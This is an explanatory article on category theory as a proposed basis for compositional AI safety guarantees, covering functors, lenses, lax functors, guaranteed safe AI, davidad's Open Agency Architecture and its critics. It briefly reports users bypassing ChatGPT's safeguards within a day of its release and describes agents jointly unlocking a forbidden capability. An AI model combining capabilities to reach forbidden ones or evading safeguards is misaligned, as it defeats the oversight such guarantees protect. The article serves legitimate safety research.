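# Category theory as a proposed foundation for compositional AI safety

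## What category theory is and what it means for safety to be compositional

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things such as functions, processes, programs or devices compose to make larger ones, and which facts about the pieces still hold once they are joined. It began in algebraic topology in the 1940s and later spread to computer science, physics and engineering. Since about 2021, a group of mathematicians and AI safety researchers has proposed it as a foundation for safety guarantees that engineers would establish for the parts of a system and then extend to the whole. The largest attempt to act on the proposal has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It is still debatable whether category theory provides working tools for such guarantees or mainly a vocabulary for ideas that engineers already had.

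### Categories and functors

A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. Whenever one arrow ends where another begins, the two have a composite, and every object has an identity arrow from itself to itself. Fong and Spivak's textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) requires two laws. Composing an arrow with an identity leaves the arrow unchanged, and grouping does not matter, so (f ; g) ; h = f ; (g ; h), where f ; g means "first f, then g". The standard example is the category of sets, where the objects are sets, the arrows are functions, and the composite of two functions applies one and then the other.

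A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and composition, so that F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g). Fong and Spivak's example is a company database. The plan of the database is a category with two objects, Employee and Department, an arrow Manager from Employee to Employee, and an arrow WorksIn from Employee to Department. A filled-in database is a functor from this plan to the category of sets. It assigns a set of actual people to Employee, a set of departments to Department, and a function to each arrow. If the company requires all employees to work in the same department as their managers, the plan includes the equation Manager ; WorksIn = WorksIn, and a database that breaks the rule is not a functor on that plan.

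Applied category theorists routinely use functors to map a plan for assembling things to what the assembled things mean or do. The equation F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g) then means that we can find out what the whole does by finding out what each part does and combining the answers.

### A composition with numbers

Arrows need not be functions. In one category, the objects are finite sets, and an arrow from X to Y gives each element of X a probability distribution over Y. A fault detector is such an arrow, from {faulty, sound} to {flag, no flag}. It flags a faulty unit with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.05. A controller is an arrow from {flag, no flag} to {stop, run}. It stops the unit with probability 0.98 if there is a flag and 0.01 if there isn't.

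To compose them, add up over what can happen in the middle:

- faulty unit: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.883
- sound unit: 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0585

The composite stops a faulty unit with probability 0.883 and a sound one with probability 0.0585. If someone later adds a brake that obeys a stop command 99 times in 100 and never acts without one, the grouping law lets them multiply 0.883 by 0.99 to get about 0.874 without looking at the detector again.

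The calculation uses the ordinary law of total probability and doesn't require category theory. It assumes that the flag is the only thing about the unit that affects the controller. If a failing unit's vibration also shakes the controller's wiring loose, 0.883 is wrong, however carefully the two makers measured their own devices.

### Monoidal categories and string diagrams

Composition puts parts in sequence. A monoidal category also lets one place objects and arrows side by side, written f ⊗ g, to model parts running in parallel. For sets, the objects side by side are pairs, and the two functions act separately: f ⊗ g sends (s, t) to (f(s), g(t)). Placing side by side has to agree with composing in sequence, which comes to the equation

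(f ⊗ g) ; (f′ ⊗ g′) = (f ; f′) ⊗ (g ; g′).

A string diagram is a drawing of boxes joined by wires that stands for an exact expression of this kind. For example, a diagram might show f followed by f′ on an upper wire and g followed by g′ on a lower one. Reading it column by column gives the left side of the equation, and reading it row by row gives the right side. The two sides are equal, so the diagram has one meaning. Engineers have long drawn boxes and wires, and the laws allow them to treat these drawings as algebra, so that sliding a box along a wire is a valid step in a proof.

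Suppose two detectors work side by side and each misses a faulty unit with probability 0.1. The parallel product multiplies these probabilities, so both miss it with probability 0.01. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that two redundant parts that each fail at a rate of 1/n fail together at a rate of 1/n² only if the failures are independent. If one dip in the power supply blinds both detectors, the true probability can be as high as 0.1, ten times the calculated figure. Drawing the power supply as a separate box with a wire to each detector corrects the diagram, but someone has to know about the power supply to include it.

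### Lenses

So far information has moved in one direction. Many systems also send something back, such as a customer's complaint, a market's price or a training procedure's correction. A lens models this with two maps. The view goes forward from A to B. The update takes the original item of A and a response to B, and produces a response to A.

An address book gives the simplest case. One lens has as its view "read the address in a customer's record" and as its update "given the record and a new address, write the address into the record". Another lens does the same for the postcode within an address. Their composite should read and change the postcode in a record. Reading is easy: read the address, then read the postcode in it. To change the postcode, one must write the new postcode into the old address, and then write the resulting address into the record. So views compose forward and updates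 compose backward:

- view(a) = view₂(view₁(a))
- update(a, r) = update₁(a, update₂(view₁(a), r))

The formula for the update contains view₁ because the inner update needs the address it is changing as an input. The backward pass therefore depends on the forward pass.

What a lens sends forward and what it receives back can be different kinds of things. For example, one lens might send x forward to x² and turn a response r into 2xr, and the next might send y forward to 3y and turn r into 3r. If x = 5, the composite sends forward 75. If the response is 1, the later lens returns 3, and the earlier one then returns 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. This is the slope of 3x² at x = 5, so the rule for composing lenses has reproduced the chain rule of calculus. This is why Crescenzi (2024), in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, presents lenses and their generalizations as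 models of neural network training, where data flow forward and corrections flow back. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, list systems of differential equations and several kinds of state machine among the systems that compose by lenses. Open games, which are pieces of games that can be joined together, also work in both directions, with moves going out and payoffs coming back.

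### When "safe" does not compose

Applied category theory has no unified definition of "compositional", as Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023) remark in *Obstructions to Compositionality*. People use the word in a weak sense for any systems that can be joined to form new systems. Safety needs a stronger sense, in which a property is compositional if its value for the whole can be worked out from its values for the parts and the way they are joined.

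Even ordinary properties can fail to be compositional. Two heaters that draw 8 A each both pass the test "draws under 10 A", but on a shared circuit with a 15 A fuse they draw 16 A and blow it. Two heaters that draw 7 A each pass the same test, and together they draw 14 A, so the fuse holds. The test results are the same in both cases but the outcomes differ, so no rule could compute the outcome from the test results alone, however carefully each heater was tested against the 10 A limit.

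A more detailed description does help. If each heater's label gives the current it draws, we can add the currents to find out whether the fuse will hold. We could also keep the pass-or-fail test and tighten the limit to 7.5 A. Any two heaters that pass are then safe together, but the test also rejects some safe pairs, such as 10 A with 3 A, and doesn't guarantee safety with a third heater. Much of the work on composing safety guarantees involves a similar choice between recording more about each part and using a cruder, more cautious test.

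Fong and Spivak trace such failures to the fact that observation discards detail. In their main example two local authorities want to know whether a disease can pass from an infected person to a vulnerable one. The first authority's records link the infected person to a third party. The second authority's records link that third party to the vulnerable person. Each looks for a complete chain in its own data, finds none and reports "no". Pool the records and the chain is there. If Φ(A) is the answer for system A, with "false" ranked below "true", and A ∨ B is the pooled system, then

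Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B),

and in this case the left side is false while the right side is true. No cleverer way of combining the two answers will repair it. The authorities must also report something about the third party.

The same thing happens with AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules by which some capabilities jointly unlock others. In one example, one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a rule makes the forbidden capability f available to anyone who has both. The two agents can reach f together, though neither can alone. Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the mathematics is old and that such cases have been known for decades in logic programming and computer security. Spera also finds that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of tool use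 contain a step that needs several capabilities at once. This shows that such steps are common, but not how often they unlock a dangerous capability. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that the safety of a system cannot follow from the safety of its individual agents.

Spera calls the failure structural and says that better component design cannot patch it. This is right if all we have for each agent is a verdict of safe or unsafe. But in Spera's own model, anyone who has the full list of each agent's capabilities can merge the lists, apply the unlocking rules until nothing new appears, and check whether the result includes f. This takes little computation. The capability lists play the same role as the current in the heater example. In practice, though, nobody has a complete list of what a large AI model can do, or of the rules.

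### Lax functors

A lax functor describes a middle case between full compositionality and none. An ordinary functor satisfies F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g), while a lax functor has only a comparison in one direction, from F(f) ; F(g) to F(f ; g). When F gives sets of possible behaviours, the comparison is usually inclusion, so any behaviour found by combining the parts is a real behaviour of the whole, but the whole may have others. The inequality for the two health authorities is a very small example. If the comparison goes from the whole to the combined parts, the functor is oplax. If the comparison is reversible, so that parts and whole determine each other, Puca and colleagues call the functor strong.

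Their example of laxity is reachability in networks joined along a shared boundary. As a small case, suppose the boundary has three points, 1, 2 and 3. The left-hand network has a link from its entrance to 1 and another from 2 to 3. The right-hand network has a link from 1 to 2 and another from 3 to its exit. Taken separately, the left network connects the entrance only to boundary point 1, and the right network connects only boundary point 3 to the exit. Since these points differ, combining the two results implies that the exit can't be reached from the entrance. But the joined network does have a path, which runs from the entrance through 1, 2 and 3 to the exit. This path crosses the boundary three times, and the separate results miss it because they only record one-way trips through each network.

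If the exit stands for a disaster, the lax direction is the wrong one for safety. Combining the parts finds only genuine routes to disaster but can miss some, so finding none doesn't show that the whole is safe. A safety argument needs the oplax direction, in which the combined descriptions cover everything the whole can do and perhaps more. This may produce false alarms, but if the combined descriptions contain no route to disaster, neither does the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something like this when they discuss simplified models of physical systems. They count a simplification as sound when it is what category theorists call an "oplax coalgebra morphism", which means that every move of the detailed system has a counterpart in the simplified one.

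Laxity is not always a defect. Puca and colleagues point to quantum theory, where physicists make use of entangled states of a joint system that no combination of its parts' states can produce. Libkind and Myers treat the lax case as the common one in systems theory. They derive some behaviours of the whole from its parts, then study how these differ from the whole's full behaviour. It is less clear how useful this is to an engineer. Puca and colleagues devised invariants that classify what a lax functor misses, but they say these contain only information already in the functor, in a possibly more tractable form. *Algorithmic and Extremal Obstructions Through the Language of Cohomology* (2024) concedes that detecting such a failure may seem of little practical use without a general method for fixing it.

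### What there is to compose in AI safety

The proposal to use category theory in AI safety concerns guarantees with three parts, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system will act, including how the system's actions affect it. A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. A certificate is a mathematical object, such as a proof, that anyone can check to confirm that the system meets its specification within the given model. For the detector and controller, the world model consists of the probabilities above and the assumption that the controller responds only to the flag. A specification might be "stop a faulty unit with probability at least 0.88, and a sound one with probability at most 0.06", and the two lines of arithmetic are the certificate.

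"World model" has another meaning in machine learning, where it usually refers to a trained network that predicts the results of an action. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of that literature, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that such a model is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Some researchers want to combine the two kinds of model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can also be formally analyzed.

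A safety certificate is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a behaviour proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this guarantees a probability of only about 0.37. They also expect accurate models of large systems to take enormous resources to build and verify, and suggest assembling them from approximate models of the parts.

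Certificates would then have to be combined too. Suppose the detector's maker certifies only that it flags a faulty unit with probability at least 0.9, and the controller's maker certifies only that it stops on a flag with probability at least 0.98. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least 0.882 that the pair stops a faulty unit, which meets the requirement of 0.88. The true probability is slightly higher, 0.883, because the controller sometimes stops a faulty unit without a flag, which neither certificate covers. The specification also limits how often the pair stops sound units, and this does not follow from the two certificates. To show it, the makers would also have to certify how often the detector raises a false flag and how often the controller stops without one.

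## How category theory reached AI safety and the argument for using it

Category theory reached AI safety through contacts between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research intended to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and the Topos Institute, which develops applied category theory. These contacts led to a joint summit in May 2021 called "Finding the Right Abstractions". Between 2022 and 2024, David Dalrymple, alone and with co-authors, published most of the argument for using category theory.

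### The 2021 summit

David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant organised the Finding the Right Abstractions summit with money from the Long Term Future Fund. It was held online in six sessions over three weeks. Hirsh writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that AI safety depends on concepts such as agency, intelligence and control, which nobody had yet turned into good mathematics. Category theory looked promising because it has given mathematicians insight into structures that numbers describe poorly.

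Ideas from some of the lectures reappeared in later proposals. Sophie Libkind described two ways for systems to interact: one system's output can become another's input, or several systems can act on a shared resource. John Baez suggested treating intelligent agents as open systems. An open system, such as a mobile phone, keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs, whereas a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gets a single input at the start. Garrabrant presented a method for inferring causes from statistical data without deciding beforehand which variables the world consists of.

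The two groups often talked past each other. Hirsh, a category theorist whose job was to record the event, noticed that when AI safety researchers proposed a way to deal with a problem, category theorists would question the concept behind it. For example, when someone spoke of controlling AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, the reply was to ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathises with such questions but admits that they must frustrate people who are trying to solve an urgent problem. In most of these conversations, Hirsh heard no explicit attempt to move from questioning concepts to providing tools. There is little reason to doubt this, since Hirsh was writing for the organisers and shared the category theorists' outlook.

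Hirsh did see how tools might come of it. Russell's paradox arises if we let any description define a set, and mathematicians avoided it by listing the permitted ways to build new sets from old ones. Perhaps AI safety researchers could likewise replace sweeping assumptions about truth or control with definite mathematical structures. Hirsh concluded that the summit had brought the communities together, and proposed a second one, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of the abstractions were suited to the job.

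### The Open Agency Architecture

Before the summit, the organisers sent round a recorded conversation between Dalrymple and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about where category theory might help with AI safety. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, gave a much more definite answer in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which proposed a way to use very powerful AI without having to trust it. The name comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which recommended giving important tasks to "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out the work, instead of to one opaque agent.

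The plan separates four jobs that a single AI agent would otherwise do together: modelling the world, finding out what people want, planning, and acting. AI systems would draft a formal world model, which people would review. Other AI systems would help people state their wishes in the language of that model. A training procedure would then search for a policy that does well in the model, and a checking algorithm would prove limits on how badly the policy could do there. Representatives of the people affected would decide whether to deploy the policy.

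davidad listed the hypotheses on which this depends. People must be able to understand a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose. They must be able to state formal conditions that make human survival likely. The checking must become feasible in time, and it must be possible to train agents with a time limit so that they don't lock the world into one course. davidad thought all of these plausible, and expected that if one failed people would notice before deployment.

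In this first version, category theory appears mainly in a footnote about uncertainty. The plan represents uncertainty by credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. For example, suppose we know only that the detector described earlier flags a faulty unit with a probability somewhere between 0.85 and 0.9. At 0.9, the detector and controller together stop a faulty unit with probability 0.883, as before. At 0.85, the probability falls to

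0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.8345.

A certificate has to hold for the whole range, so it can guarantee 0.83 but not 0.88. The method lets the modeller use probabilities where they are known and assume the worst where they aren't. Mathematicians have rediscovered it several times, under names such as "imprecise probability" and "infra-Bayesianism". davidad credits category theory with separating the common idea from the peculiarities of each version, and with connecting it to existing algorithms for checking models. Separating out the common idea clarifies known mathematics, but the connection to algorithms could be more useful if they work on the kind of world models he has in mind.

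A larger role for category theory emerged in April 2023, when Kolly and Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan that davidad proofread. They compare the world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and expect it to be too complex to write in Python. It would have to combine several kinds of differential equation, random processes that move in discrete steps or continuously, and networks of probabilistic causes. Davidad was looking to category theory for one formal framework, which Kolly and Segerie call a "meta-ontology", that could hold all of these. They considered the lack of one the main bottleneck.

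### From a plan to a research programme

Two months later davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, took up this bottleneck. One of their examples is an electricity grid, whose operators must decide when to switch power stations on and off and when to charge or discharge storage. They want to know the probability of some future event, such as a blackout, given what they have observed and what they might do. Davidad and Lynch write this as

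Pr(Q(x(t)) | o, do a),

where x(t) is the future course of the system, Q is a yes-or-no question about it, o is the observed data and a is the action. The word "do" marks the difference between carrying out an action and merely observing that it happened. The aim of the programme is to make such questions well defined even when answering them requires models from several sciences. Davidad and Lynch hope that machine learning will increasingly be able to compute the answers.

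The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues followed in May 2024. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. It covers a family of approaches, which it calls "guaranteed safe AI", and is much less committed to category theory than the 2023 post. By then davidad was running ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and had marked the Open Agency Architecture as largely outdated by that programme.

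Taken together, these documents support an argument with four premises:

1. Strong assurance about a powerful AI system requires an explicit world model, a specification and a certificate.
2. No single modelling formalism covers the systems that matter, and no single team can write the whole model.
3. The models therefore need a common substrate in which people can combine different formalisms.
4. Category theory is the best available theory of such combination.

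Someone could accept the first premise and reject the rest, and several supporters of guaranteed safe AI seem to care little about the fourth.

### Why a world model

Developers currently rely mainly on tests to decide whether an AI system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers can miss a serious fault. Evaluators had studied ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But that estimate no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

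A proof can avoid some of these problems, but without a world model it can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. To prove that an output won't harm anyone, we also need a description of what happens in the world after it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules from which to prove claims about the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the rover's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80% in place.

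Biology is a harder case, because Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, the state of the art was a 20-minute simulation of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden defects or backdoors.

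One reply from proponents is that Dickson asks for too much. Martinez Suñe responds that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, since the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. Another commenter notes that Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower targets than "harmless DNA", such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This seems right, and it makes the premise much easier to defend for particular machines, but the guarantee then doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

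Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen authors, replied to Dickson at length in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that engineers can design systems so that they are easy to verify, and that a proof need not simulate everything. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m x″ = −k x, where x is the distance from rest, m the mass and k the stiffness. Its energy is

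E = ½ m (x′)² + ½ k x².

The rate of change of E is x′(m x″ + k x), which is zero by the equation of motion. So E is constant, and the weight can never be further from its rest position than √(2E/k). This limit holds for all future time, and proving it takes no simulation. Another commenter doubted that complex systems built from neural networks have such simplifications. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought we could still impose constraints on them and prove that the systems obey them.

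Dalrymple and colleagues make three more general points. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

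The second point is the weakest. A dangerous AI system might predict the world with a huge learned model that no human can audit, whereas the plan requires one that humans can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues say that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when modelling people. They propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring a proof that covers all of them. A critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce such a set for human psychology. The proof is unsound if the set omits some way people can be manipulated, but including every conceivable reaction may leave little that can be proved. In comments on his plan, davidad says he used to criticise Russell on the grounds that the map is not the territory, but now finds good enough maps plausible, probably only with credal sets.

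### One formalism or many

Davidad and Lynch give eight reasons why large systems are hard to model, and an electricity grid illustrates most of them. The voltage changes continuously, while the switches are either on or off. The weather is random, and forecasters can attach probabilities to it, but we may have no sensible probabilities for what an attacker will do. The grid is also connected to things outside the model, such as fuel markets and neighbouring grids. Each of these features has well-developed formalisms, but specialists in one often can't read the others.

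But one general-purpose formalism might be enough. Omohundro says that Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics and checking proofs, can encode all of mathematics, including the foundations of physics, engineering and economics. He expects AI systems to translate textbooks and design rules into it. If every model can be written in Lean, it isn't obvious why we need a theory of how to combine formalisms.

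Davidad and Lynch answer that they don't want a single definition of "system". Theorems about smooth systems may fail for systems that jump, so modellers benefit from keeping the smooth ones in a separate class. To join a smooth system to one that jumps, they would translate the smooth one into a wider class that contains both. Lean doesn't settle how to do this. One team might correctly encode a battery as a differential equation, and another might correctly encode demand as a random process, but someone still has to define what it means to connect the two. They could write that definition in Lean, so Omohundro is probably right that we could use one language for checking proofs, but we would still need several kinds of model.

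The claim that no single team can write the model is less controversial. Davidad's plan calls for a version-control system, like those programmers use, that would record who had reviewed each part of the model, whose judgement others relied on, and where reviewers had agreed to disagree. Each change should be small enough for one expert to understand fully. He compares this with Google's code, which he says has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people.

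Programmers at Google can read the language they review, though. Kolly and Segerie worry that experts would struggle to check a model written in an abstract common framework, and they report a claim that only three people fully understand infra-Bayesianism. A framework that combines everyone's models is of limited use if battery experts can't tell whether it describes their battery correctly.

### A common substrate and what may escape it

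To combine models, we need to specify the interfaces between them. Davidad and Lynch describe an interface as a boundary where a model makes no predictions of its own but on which its predictions depend. For example, a model of a battery doesn't predict how much current the grid will draw, but it needs that figure to predict the battery's charge. Connecting it to a model of the grid supplies the figure.

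The combined model also has to obey some laws, and one of those they propose concerns time. Write T_s K for what we can conclude about a system after time s if we start with knowledge K. Then they require

T_s T_t K ⇒ T_{s+t} K,

so that whatever we conclude from one long step must already follow from two shorter ones. Suppose that a battery loses between 1 and 2 units of charge each hour. Two one-hour steps give a loss between 2 and 4 units. A single two-hour step may give the vaguer answer "between 1 and 5", because this follows from "between 2 and 4". It may not give "exactly 3", which claims more than the shorter steps support. Modellers can then save computation by taking long steps, knowing that they lose detail but don't wrongly rule anything out. The condition is a one-way comparison, like those of the lax functors described earlier.

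None of this helps with interactions that the interfaces leave out. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a program that communicates with other computers on the internet. Even if we can prove that the program does what its designer wants, it is much harder to prove that no sequence of innocent-looking messages from it will ever trigger an unknown bug in some old database server, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might reach. The same problem exists in hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines that ran them.

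Their definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. For hardware, they suggest starting with simple components, such as sensors and memory devices, with proofs that reach down to the physics and a protocol that reveals tampering. More complicated systems would then inherit their safety from these components. Davidad says his plan already rules out tampering with sensors because the checking covers the entire world model. However, the checking can rule out only the kinds of tampering that the world model can represent.

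A more promising reply is to forbid whatever hasn't been proved safe. Omohundro wants infrastructure to refuse every request from an AI system that doesn't come with a proof that it obeys the rules. Many unknown dangers would then lead to refusals, which have drawbacks but aren't catastrophic. However, this doesn't fully deal with the database bug. The messages that trigger it look harmless, so a rule that permits ordinary messages would permit these too, unless someone had also verified the server. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article understood davidad to require formally verifying everything on the computer. Davidad had estimated that building a good enough world model would cost no more than the Large Hadron Collider, which the reviewer thought very implausible given that requirement.

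People also disagree about whether the models of different sciences connect at all. In the same discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter argued that physicists can get from the theory of elementary particles to the behaviour of ordinary materials by a series of approximations, knowing at each stage what they leave out. Another replied that in most cases nobody knows how the levels connect, so engineers rely on measurements at the higher level and add large safety margins. This commenter said no one could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure from particle physics alone, without having seen it happen. A common substrate lets us state what a correct translation between two levels would be, but physicists still have to find it, and if the second commenter is right, they will often have only an empirical rule to offer.

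### Why category theory

Davidad and Lynch say that category theory is the "only conceptual technology and intellectual tradition of sufficient maturity and breadth" for this task, because it is already a theory of how different kinds of structure relate to one another. They rely in particular on work by David Jaz Myers, who had also lectured at the 2021 summit. Myers defines a "dynamical systems doctrine", which specifies, for a class of systems, what counts as a system, what it means to compare two of them, and what it means to compose them. Once modellers have specified these precisely for each class, they can ask whether there is a functor from one class to another, which would translate systems while respecting how they fit together.

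At the time this was a hope, and davidad and Lynch proposed some conjectures to test it. One concerns systems whose state can drift steadily, jitter at random and jump suddenly, as a power grid's does when demand fluctuates and a power station fails. They conjecture that such systems form a doctrine in which they can be joined as easily as ordinary differential equations. Another is that some doctrine can reproduce the standard mathematics of cause and effect, in which an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. They thought this plausible because one can split the state of a dynamical system into parts, fix one part, and let time run on. They considered it more speculative that a single doctrine could do both.

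An engineer might answer that people routinely combine models without category theory. Teams using different models already build aircraft and power stations together. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves explain how to build a safety proof from proofs about components in ordinary computer science terms, without mentioning categories or functors. An engineer breaks the overall requirement into requirements on the parts and verifies each one. When an AI component has no specification of its own, as with a neural network that recognises objects for a self-driving car, existing techniques can automatically work out what the rest of the system needs from it.

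Davidad and Lynch partly concede the point. They say their approach could be useful without advancing the state of the art in concrete solutions or theorems, since brilliant mathematical physicists have worked on such systems for generations. They promise better organisation, which would make it easier to produce analyses that a computer can verify and a person can interpret, with less code. In current practice, they say, the only definition of a complex model is often the program that runs it. If that program is 100,000 lines of Python with no precise mathematical meaning, it is hard to know how far to trust its results on new inputs, and there is nothing to check a faster approximation against.

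This is a real problem, but any precise mathematical definition of the model would solve it, with or without category theory. The case for category theory in particular depends on how often people need to translate between classes of model and reuse what they have proved. Engineers could probably write the translations by hand for two or three formalisms, but a dozen formalisms make 66 pairs, and a general theory of translation might then save a great deal of work.

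Critics have asked for a demonstration. The reviewer who doubted davidad's cost estimate also complained that the technical work had gone mostly into mathematical foundations, and would have preferred small prototypes that tested the most doubtful parts of the plan. The 2023 explanation had suggested building a toy version of Super Mario with credal sets and then applying the same methods to electricity grids. In a review written about two years later, one of its two authors found no public sign that anyone had done so, and called the lack of prototypes their main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. A working model of even a small grid would also help to settle whether category theory is necessary, because another team could try to build the same model with ordinary engineering tools and compare the effort.

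## Telling a working tool from an organizing language

Before two teams can compare their effort in this way, they have to agree on what category theory is supposed to contribute. It can supply four things, and each has its own test:

- A notation, such as string diagrams. Could people write the same facts as briefly in ordinary symbols, and calculate with them as reliably?
- A definition that unifies known cases, as the definition of a lens covers both address books and the chain rule. Could someone explain what the cases share just as easily without it?
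- A theorem that carries results from one case to another. Could someone prove the new result directly with about the same work?
- An algorithm or program that measurably beats the alternatives. Could a programmer who had never heard of categories have written an equally good one in the same time?

All four tests check whether someone could state, prove or code the same result just as easily without the categorical vocabulary. If so, category theory is only an organizing language for that result; otherwise, it is a working tool. Even a notation can be a working tool. Roman and Arabic numerals express the same whole numbers, but multiplication is much easier with Arabic ones.

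One can nearly always get the same result without category theory, so the comparison has to include how much effort each method takes. In *Category theory is just a language*, Nicodemus (2023) asked an online forum of category theorists how to argue about whether a new perspective is worth having. Evan Washington replied that different programming languages can compute the same functions, yet programmers don't write everything in machine code. John Baez added that people can swim across the English Channel, but this doesn't make boats unnecessary.

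A theory's contribution is hard to measure, because the theory can guide a discovery and then disappear from its presentation. The mathematician John D. Cook gives an example in *Applied category theory*. Erik Meijer told him that categorical thinking had guided the design of LINQ, which lets programmers write database queries inside ordinary code. Programmers can use LINQ without knowing any category theory, so studying the finished product would not reveal the theory's influence. Cook, who remains sceptical of many claimed applications, had never before heard of category theory guiding a practical discovery instead of restating it afterwards. We rarely find out what would have happened without the theory, but quantum computing offers something close to an experiment.

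### The ZX-calculus

A quantum circuit is a sequence of basic operations, called gates, on quantum bits, or qubits. Error-corrected quantum computers can carry out one family of gates, the Clifford gates, with fairly few resources. They also need at least one gate outside that family, usually the T gate, which typically takes ten times the resources or more. Finding an equivalent circuit with fewer T gates is therefore valuable.

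The ZX-calculus is a language of string diagrams for this purpose. It grew out of work in which the physicist Bob Coecke and others applied category theory to quantum mechanics. The boxes in its diagrams are called spiders. A Z-spider with phase α stands for the linear map

|0…0⟩⟨0…0| + e^{iα} |1…1⟩⟨1…1|,

which keeps the part of the state where every qubit is 0, multiplies the part where every qubit is 1 by e^{iα}, and discards the rest. With one wire in and one wire out, a phase of π/4 gives the T gate. If a wire joins two Z-spiders, they fuse into one and their phases add.

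Suppose a circuit applies a T gate to the first of two qubits, then a CNOT gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1, and then another T gate to the first qubit. In the diagram of a CNOT, the first qubit passes through a Z-spider with phase 0. The three Z-spiders on the first qubit therefore fuse into one with phase π/4 + 0 + π/4 = π/2. This is a Clifford phase, so the circuit no longer needs any T gates.

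An engineer could spot this saving without a diagram, but savings are harder to find when other gates separate the two T gates. Kissinger and van de Wetering (2019), in *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus*, turn the whole circuit into a diagram and simplify it in ways that have no counterpart in circuits. They record which phases combine, then make the same changes to the phases in the original circuit. On 36 standard circuits, their program, PyZX, needed fewer T gates than the best earlier results on 6, the same number on 20 and more on 10. It reduced one circuit from 567 T gates to 279, where the previous best was 400. On a circuit for finite-field multiplication, it left 264 T gates, while an older optimizer called TODD left 216. Running TODD after PyZX beat the earlier results on 20 circuits and was never worse.

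The simplifier can also check circuits. If one circuit undoes another, a diagram of the two in sequence should reduce to plain wires. All of PyZX's optimized circuits passed this test. All but one of the circuits from a rival optimizer also passed, and a separate tool confirmed that the remaining circuit was wrong.

PyZX therefore seemed to beat the alternatives because of its categorical content. But a few days after the first version of the paper appeared, Zhang and Chen reported nearly identical numbers from a method based on products of rotations, without the ZX-calculus. A thesis on the ZX method, *Quantum Theory from Principles, Quantum Software from Diagrams* (2021), reports the same T-count for both methods on every circuit tested with both, and suggests that they may be doing the same thing in different languages. We don't know how much work each team put in, but category theory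 was not necessary for these savings. PyZX's average advantage over other optimizers was also small. *A Verified Optimizer for Quantum Circuits* (2019) gives an average T-gate reduction of 43.8% for PyZX, 42.3% for an optimizer by Nam and colleagues, and 40.9% for one by Amy and colleagues.

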